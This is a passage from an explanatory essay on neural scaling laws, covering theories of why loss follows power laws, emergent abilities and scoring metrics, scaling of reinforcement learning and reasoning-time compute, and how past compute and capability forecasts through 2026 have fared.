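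The theory also fits poorly with exponents that were already known. It predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent, α. But the data exponent is larger both in the results from Kaplan's group (0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters) and in the corrected fit to DeepMind's runs (0.366 and 0.348).

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that predictions for most tokens improve gradually over several model sizes, and that their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the theory leaves out how skills build on one another. The exponent also depends on how the model learns the skills, not only on how often each one occurs. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), when the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k², the loss falls with training steps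 with an exponent of 1/2 if the time to learn each skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. The exponent is 1 if the model learns the skills one after another and each takes the same time.

### Random walks on random graphs

In both theories the power law comes from some structure in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested whether the power law would remain without that structure. They joined random pairs of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links, giving each point around 13 neighbours. A walker moved from point to point, choosing each neighbour with equal probability, and a two-layer transformer predicted the next point. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law.

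The loss followed one anyway, with an irreducible loss underneath. A power law fitted the data curves over 20 times better than an exponential, measured by squared error, and the model-size curves about 7 times better. Barkeshli and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on sequences that came progressively closer to real language:

| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
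|---|---|---|
| Random walks, no power laws | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random walks on a graph where the number of links follows a power law | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Tokens drawn using only the previous token, with frequencies from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

This result shows that the loss can follow a power law without one in the data. In the random walks, all steps are about equally common, so the network cannot learn them in order of frequency. The argument from dimension also seems not to apply, because the points are symbols with no distances between them. However, a network turns symbols into vectors and might create a space with distances that way. Barkeshli and colleagues leave open the similar possibility that power laws develop inside the network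 during training.

Data may still affect the slope in this experiment, since the exponent for parameters halves between the first row and the last. The exponents are also unstable. On a bigger random graph, with 50,000 points and 2 million links, they were 2.44 and 1.36. Power laws seem to be easy to get, so finding one is weak evidence about why it is there or how long it will last.

### A slope set by the network

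Other theories derive the exponent from the network. A language model's output goes through a softmax, so confident predictions need large scores. Let β be the typical size of the scores. If the model already ranks the options correctly but β is still too small, the remaining loss comes mostly from close calls, where the top two scores, divided by β, differ by less than about 1/β. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/β, so the loss is too.

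The slope of 1/β is −1/β², so gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to 1/β². This makes β³ grow in proportion to the training time τ, so β grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss above the floor falls as τ^(−1/3). Training ten times as long reduces that loss by 54% for any text that contains some close calls.

Attention layers also contain a softmax. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) showed in small artificial models that a softmax anywhere in the network can produce the same exponent. In the Pythia models, the scores in some attention heads grew with an exponent near one third late in training, but those in the output layer did not.

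For model size, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that networks represent more features than their vectors have entries, so the features overlap. The resulting interference shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of entries. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine this result with a similar one for the number of layers. If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, its parameter count N increases with the cube of its width, so the loss above the floor falls as N^(−1/3). With the best split of compute C between N and the amount of training data D, that loss falls as C^(−1/6), so ten times the compute reduces it by 32%.

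The data exponents from DeepMind's experiments, 0.28 as published and 0.37 as refitted, fall on either side of one third. But when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same data separately for each model size, they got exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41, so one third is a reasonable guess but not an established constant.

Liu and Gore would expect better text or a better design to lower the curve without changing its slope, which would make extrapolation easier. They also suggest that both families of theory could be right at different stages of training, with exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that depend on the data early on and an exponent of one third later. If so, a line fitted to short runs would overestimate the loss of long ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats the origin of the exponents as an open question.

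### Fits that leave out the floor

Michaud's exponent of 0.083 for Pythia comes from fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, which leaves out the irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues included it when they refitted the same models, and got an exponent nearly twice as large and a squared error almost ten times smaller.

In an invented example, one forecast of loss is a power law with exponent 0.083, which is a straight line on log-log axes. The other falls with exponent 0.15 above a floor of 1.09, so it curves. Both start at a loss of 3.00 and agree again at a hundred times the size, and in between they differ by less than 0.04.

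| Model size, relative to the start | Straight line | Curve with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 10,000 | 1.40 | 1.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 1.33 |

In the last row, the straight line falls below the floor, to a loss no model could reach. Fits that include a floor are not fully reliable either. When Barkeshli and colleagues changed the range of runs included, the constants changed in nearly all of these fits.

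### Choosing the examples

The usual scaling laws apply to training examples picked at random, most of which add little to what a model has already learned. Suppose the task is to find a cut-off between 0 and 1 from examples labelled "above" or "below". Twenty random examples narrow its location to a gap of about 0.1. If each example is instead chosen from the middle of the remaining gap, it halves the gap, so twenty examples narrow it to about a millionth and the error falls exponentially with the number of examples.

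Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, showed that error can fall exponentially, faster than a power law, for perceptrons that train only on the hardest examples in a large collection. Keeping a fixed fraction of the collection helps at first, but then the error returns to the ordinary power law, so the fraction has to shrink as the collection grows. The ranking by difficulty also has to be nearly perfect. If the model that ranks the examples is 10° off the true dividing line, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brings no further gain, and at 20° the limit is 46%. When there is little data to start with, it is better to keep the easy examples.

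Their image networks beat the power law in some cases, including on ImageNet. The saving there was modest, since only a few ranking methods matched training on the full set, and those needed about 80% of the images. The team's own method was one of them and needs no labels. It groups similar images and counts an image as hard if it lies far from the centre of its group. ImageNet may be unusually hard to shrink because people had already selected its images. When the team fine-tuned a network pretrained on a larger image collection, training on 10% of the small CIFAR-10 dataset worked as well as training on all of it.

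Discarding a fifth of the images reduces the data needed for training by a one-time factor of 1.25. A steeper slope would require discarding most of the images, and *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example fail once they keep 30% or less. Selection also saves more training compute than collection effort, because the examples must be collected before any can be selected. In the cut-off example, someone needs about a million random examples before one is likely to lie within a millionth of the answer. In a forecast, better selection mostly lowers the loss curve rather than making it steeper. The shift can still be large for messy web text, where newer collections cut the compute needed twelvefold in Patel and Han's experiments.

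### Different text, different slopes

Published scaling laws usually describe loss averaged over many kinds of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three text collections, using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP each, and compared how fast the loss fell on different tests. If the losses on two kinds of text scale with training compute C as C^(b₁) and C^(b₂), their ratio scales as C^(b₁ − b₂), so even a small difference between the exponents eventually matters.

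On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the gap between subjects narrowed with scale. In models trained on one of the datasets, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss on science and mathematics questions from 2.45 to 1.56 and the loss on humanities questions from 3.16 to 1.61. The humanities loss went from 29% higher to 3% higher. Held and colleagues see this as a gap that closes with scale. But the formula allows the losses to cross, and another hundredfold increase at the same rates would make the humanities loss 17% lower. That seems unlikely, so at least one of the two exponents probably has to change.

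Regional varieties of English did not converge in the same way. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canadian writing, stayed about the same for Singapore, and widened by up to 0.9% for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. With one text collection, models did slightly better on Nigerian than on Singaporean English at first, and the order reversed at about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Across ten varieties, the trend correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers online in each country when the test texts were collected. The gaps changed because of model size, since giving a small model of fixed size more text improved its performance on all the varieties in parallel.

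An average of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. Suppose loss falls with compute with an exponent of 0.15 on half of a test text and 0.05 on the other half, and both halves start with equal loss. The combined slope is 0.10 at first. After a millionfold increase in compute, the first half contributes only a fifth of the total loss, and the slope has dropped to 0.07. A single exponent fitted to the early runs would therefore predict too low a loss for the later ones, even though each half follows its power law exactly.

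## Whether lower loss predicts new abilities

Predicting a model's abilities from a scaling law depends on three separate claims: that loss falls predictably as compute grows, that average benchmark scores follow loss, and that people can predict particular abilities before any model has them. There is good evidence that loss falls predictably, though the slope can change. Loss on one body of text also helps predict loss on another. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted power laws that link the two and extrapolated them to about twenty times the training compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points out that research on specific abilities is much less conclusive.

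### What GPT-3's perplexity could tell a forecaster

In 2021, AI forecasters argued online about how surprising GPT-3 had been. One had plotted language models' results on the Penn Treebank over time and considered GPT-3 a modest jump, because it was only one or two years ahead of the trend.

A critic replied that GPT-3's perplexity had nothing to do with its importance. The model mattered for its abilities, such as learning a new task from a few examples, and nobody had known at what perplexity that would begin. The critic asked how low perplexity would have to go before a model could break into computers or earn enough to pay for its successor. The trend line could not be used to answer this. Hundreds of abilities could each appear abruptly and still average out to a smooth curve, much as happened with the 500 parity problems of Michaud's group.

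The other side replied that people usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about, and that these scores often move with perplexity. Google researchers had found an almost linear relation between a chatbot's perplexity and how sensible and specific people found its answers. Those defending extrapolation also found it suspicious that the alleged jumps were in things that are hard to measure, so they challenged the critics to name a jump in advance and bet on it. One participant compared perplexity to Moore's law, from which people could predict a lot more progress but not the iPhone. The critics admitted that recognising the right milestone in hindsight is far easier than defining it beforehand.

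The two sides were mostly defending different claims. A smooth trend in perplexity is good evidence that the next model will be better overall, but none of the participants could use it to predict a particular ability.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases of this kind. They call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against training compute, the models guess at random up to some size and then do much better than chance. These are some of the sizes at which abilities appeared (LaMDA and PaLM are Google language models):

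| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers by writing out the steps, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving more word problems when prompted to write out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
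| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows that a flat curve can be misleading. GPT-3 failed this test at every size, and its creators suggested that its network design or its training on next-word prediction might be the cause. PaLM shared both features and passed once it was large enough.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities in the table don't always appear at the sizes listed. Better training text can make an ability appear in a smaller model. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) mention in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it trained on more and better-filtered text.

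### The same answers under a different metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in ability come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a task has ten independent steps that each succeed with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 therefore raises the success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%.

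The next table assumes that scaling up a model halves its loss per step each time, which is as smooth as progress can be:

| Loss per step | Chance that one step is right | Average number of wrong steps in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.35 | 71% | 2.9 | 3% |
| 0.17 | 84% | 1.6 | 18% |
| 0.087 | 92% | 0.8 | 42% |
| 0.043 | 96% | 0.4 | 65% |

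The number of wrong steps falls steadily, while the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero and then climbs. A small test makes the climb look more sudden. The model in the top row gets about one question in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether arithmetic ability appears suddenly as models grow, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Scores jumped with model size when they counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance.

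"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reviewed the published claims of emergence on BIG-bench and found that more than 92% involved one of two metrics, an exact match with the correct answer or a multiple-choice grade. A multiple-choice grade hides gradual progress because a model gets no credit if it gives the right option a probability of 0.24 and a wrong one 0.26, but full credit if the two numbers are swapped.

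A jump in a score is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Knowing this does not make the jump easier to forecast, because a forecaster would need to know how many steps a task has and how reliable the model will be at each one. If the model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, it succeeds at a ten-step task 60% of the time and a hundred-step task 0.6% of the time. In practice, steps are not independent, because a model can notice a mistake and correct it. Users also often care about the strict metric, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

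Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument when they found that, on six emergent tasks, loss improved with model size even while scores stayed near chance. But they could not use the loss to predict the size at which scores would rise.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du and colleagues tested whether a model's loss predicts its test scores. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions also used to test GPT-3, the rank correlation between score and loss was −0.996, where −1 means that a lower loss always goes with a higher score.

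On eight of the datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, and a set of mathematical word problems in two languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when the team scored the exam questions with a continuous metric, the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

A third metric, the *Brier score*, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. But a model can improve its score without knowing more. One that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. This weakens one piece of evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues, who had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps by switching to the Brier score.

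The results of Du and colleagues support the claim that scores follow loss, at least among models trained in the same way on the same text. They give less support to the idea that loss can predict new abilities. Someone who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen four flat lines and no sign of where scores would start to rise. The 2.2 threshold also holds only for this text and vocabulary.

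### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning. A model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers measure progress by the share of problems solved, so the scaling laws for loss do not apply directly.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law that does. They found that an S-shaped curve fits the success rate better than a power law:

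success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness. For example, with a starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, an M of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, the success rate reaches 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 8,000 and 58% after 32,000.

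A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the next 50,000. The curve's ceiling depended on the training method, and using more precise arithmetic in the last layer alone raised it from 52% to 61%. As in pretraining, some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more. The forecasts were also limited to mathematics problems of the same kind as those in training.

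In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and some programming, then extrapolated both runs to nearly twice the compute. The forecasts held up in mathematics but were less reliable in programming and planning. Within the range they fitted, the S-shaped curve was often almost indistinguishable from a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Beyond that range, each method was more accurate for one of the two runs.

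Gains in one subject did not always carry over to others. When Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two different models on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. When they gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem, RL most often raised the share of problems a model solved on one attempt and lowered the share it solved at least once. This suggests that RL mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do. There were exceptions, including a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, where RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024 attempts.

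Pretraining loss still matters in this setting. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chess, where they had enough compute to vary both pretraining and RL. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 with more RL. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

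The best share of compute to give RL grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to correct moves it had almost never chosen before, and sometimes reinforced wrong ones. So in these experiments, loss predicted the average score well even after RL, but it would not have predicted which puzzles a model would learn to solve.

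### Longer reasoning at answer time

RL also taught models to make good use of long chains of reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. A developer can therefore raise scores either by using more compute for RL during training or by letting the finished model write more. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two methods using charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model.

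On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more compute at answer time raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning (RL) compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At about 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, matching the 60-point gain would take between three and four tenfold increases. Ord rounds this to four, or 10,000 times the compute. A later chart that includes o1's successor, o3, supports the rounding, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

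Ord then estimated how much more RL compute would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies estimated that about 1,000 times more compute at answer time gives a similar improvement. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as answer-time compute, so it would take about a million times more RL compute. The early increases were cheap because RL started as about 1% of the cost of training. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, which xAI's chart suggests happened with Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5. Ord concluded in late 2025 that cheap gains from RL would end after another jump or two, leaving longer reasoning as the way to improve performance, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

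Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, but is cautious about the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes of its original chart and the slopes come from a handful of points. Methods have probably improved too, since the best recipe of Khatri and colleagues gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a common older one, though at a much smaller scale. The cost of a given ability also falls quickly. An OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A newer one needed about 5 million that December, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

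Falling costs ease Ord's worry about a lasting burden more than his worry about progress, because they make last year's abilities cheap, but the first model to reach a new level may still need very long outputs. Ord also assumed that progress from pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's loss records have since shown it speeding up in 2026.

Loss can't fully predict a model's abilities, because two models with the same pretraining can differ greatly in what they can do. Ord compares two Anthropic models, one of which, a reasoning model, was probably made from the other by adding RL. With outputs of similar length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. But it could make use of outputs about 30 times longer, and then it did far better.

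### Capability scores since 2024

If RL and longer reasoning added abilities beyond what pretraining gave, overall scores should have risen faster once developers adopted them. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. With data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The research group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, between the two dates, so the speedups only roughly match the arrival of reasoning models.

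Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later tested this more carefully by comparing how well eight kinds of curve predicted results not used to fit them. Three of four measures had accelerated: the index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data do not determine a growth rate. The effects of RL and longer reasoning also cannot be separated in these data, because developers adopted both within the same few months.

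The size of the acceleration depends partly on the scale used to measure ability. The index assumes that a model's chance of answering a question follows an S-shaped curve in its ability, so a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. Nobody knows whether those are equal gains in ability. Researchers also keep writing new benchmarks to separate the newest models from one another, which could distort several measures in the same direction.

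The fourth measure, a score on WeirdML, did not change pace. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI built this score with a similar S-shaped formula, so the formula alone does not produce an acceleration. Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not concentrated on. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so RL is easiest to apply. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models existed, which may be too little data to reveal a change.

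## Forecasts based on scaling trends and how they fared

Forecasters who use scaling laws usually project how much compute developers will use in some future year, calculate the loss of a model trained with that much compute, and infer what such a model will be able to do. Errors in one step carry over to the next.

In this invented example, a model has a loss of 1.00 today, and the forecast is for its loss in five years. Compute grows either threefold or fivefold a year. One formula is a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05. The other has a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.10 for the loss above it, so both curves start with the same slope.

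| Growth in compute per year | Growth over five years | Loss, pure power law | Loss with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 243× | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 5× | 3,125× | 0.67 | 0.72 |

A 13-fold difference in compute changes the loss by less than 0.1, and the choice of formula changes it by even less. The four forecasts look fairly close together, but the last step, predicting abilities from the loss, is much harder because thresholds like the loss of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found don't carry over to other text.

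### Matching the brain

Before scaling laws existed, forecasters had no formula relating computing power to model performance. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast machine ability directly from hardware in his 1998 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He estimated that the retina detects edges and movements about 10 million times a second and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which gives 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second and predicted that cheap machines would reach this in the 2020s.

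Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000 (about $1,000 in 1998 dollars), can do roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. But buying this card does not give anyone a machine with human abilities. It would need more than 6,000 years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4. His calculation covers the speed of a working brain but not the computation needed to train one.

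In her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest estimate was the computation a human brain does during childhood and youth, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Her highest was the computation done over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to figures in between. After projecting spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, she arrived at a median date of about 2050 for such a model.

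That date is still far off, but some of her assumptions can already be checked. GPT-4 used 20 times the compute of the lowest estimate and did not bring a second Industrial Revolution, which fits the small weight she gave that estimate. She was too pessimistic about algorithmic efficiency, expecting the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, or about a fivefold saving in six years. Patel and Han measured about a 44-fold saving over six years in their experiments, and the rate estimated by Ho and colleagues implies almost 400-fold.

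In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate research would be enough to bring about the other changes. By November 2026, she was writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 forecast now looks much too slow, but its separate parts make it possible to see where the error came from. Minsky and Papert's 1988 prediction that large networks would fail to scale up was not divided into parts that could be corrected separately.

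### Epoch AI's limits to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined the first step on its own in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* The study estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, median estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Production of AI chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in moving data between and within chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

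Power was the tightest constraint, so the study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Compute has followed this path closely so far. If it had grown exactly fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released that month. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the start of 2030 would then require 3.8-fold growth a year, and compute for the leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year. The study also forecast single sites with 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, and developers planned to complete the first sites of about 1 gigawatt in 2026.

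The estimate for data is harder to check. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, while Epoch AI has estimated that the indexed web contains roughly 500 trillion tokens of text. The study's higher limit therefore depends on images, video and synthetic text, and no run has yet been large enough to test whether these are good substitutes for web text.

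Developers have also changed what they use compute for. If about half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, as xAI's chart suggests, its pretraining run used only about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An accurate forecast of total compute can therefore lead to an overly optimistic forecast of loss.

### Extrapolating abilities directly

Some forecasters extrapolate a measure of ability instead of compute or loss. In March 2025, METR reported that models' time horizons on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR forecast from this trend that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026).

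The forecast date for month-long tasks depends heavily on the doubling time for task length. The best model at the time managed tasks of about an hour, and a working month is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings more. Doubling every 210 days would reach a month in mid-2029, and doubling every 135 days would do so in late 2027. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured the faster rate for 2025. He was checking an argument that very fast progress was likely that year because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which case models might have reached eight-hour tasks by August. They had not, and there had been no very large jumps. Progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, but slower than the argument for a sharp break predicted.

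### The plateau of late 2024

In November 2024, news reports described OpenAI's next large model as a smaller advance over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. A month later, Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He compared data to fossil fuel, since there is only one internet and developers had already used most of it.

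Two years later, on November 22, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, made public the loss of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

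| Base model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| The level at which models began resolving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |

The sceptics of 2024 were partly right. OpenAI released the large model from the news reports in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that each 0.5 increase in OpenAI's version numbers took about ten times the pretraining compute. Under the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute should have lowered the loss from 0.91 to about 0.81, but GPT-4.5 reached only 0.876. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the base model of GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better than GPT-4's. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress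 from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and longer reasoning.

Sutskever's prediction fared worse as a forecast. Base models began improving again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was larger than everything OpenAI had achieved since GPT-4. If the supply of text had held pretraining back, OpenAI found a way around it.

The loss is also flat in those years partly because of which models OpenAI chose to release. GPT-4.5 already had a loss of 0.876 in early 2025, and GPT-5.5 had about the same loss more than a year later. In between, OpenAI mostly released models built on weaker base models than GPT-4.5. A plot of loss against release date therefore reflects OpenAI's choices about what to sell as well as its technical ability.

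### Seven times faster

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, where Cotra now works. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an even better internal model that OpenAI had not released.

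Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If compute grows by the same factor every year, a pure power law reduces the loss by the same percentage each year, so the absolute drop gets slightly smaller. If the loss has a floor, the annual drop shrinks faster. For the loss to start falling more quickly, either compute has to grow faster than before or methods and data have to improve faster.

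By a rough calculation, with an exponent of 0.05 and fivefold annual growth in compute, the loss should fall by about 8% a year, or 0.07 from a starting point of 0.90. METR's first slope is a third of that, and its second is more than twice that. But from GPT-4 to the level of 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.04 a year. With the same exponent, this would take about 37 times more compute, or a little under three times more each year. Compute for the leading models grew faster than that, even before counting better methods, so OpenAI's loss did not fall faster over the whole period than the 2020 law implies. The fall was surprisingly uneven, with very little of it in the first three years and most of it in less than one. These figures are good only to an order of magnitude, because the exponent comes from web text and much smaller models.

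### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI released several years of delayed progress at once. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis that METR should have included. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it did, it could train several larger models in quick succession with compute it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are long enough. The timing fits METR's breakpoint, and the result of the rough calculation above is also what one would expect from a company catching up with a trend. But gw's evidence consists of public remarks and guesses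 about which model is which.

Better methods or better data could also lower the loss without more compute. This is hard to separate from the first explanation because many methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). So a company would tend to adopt them just as it enlarges its runs.

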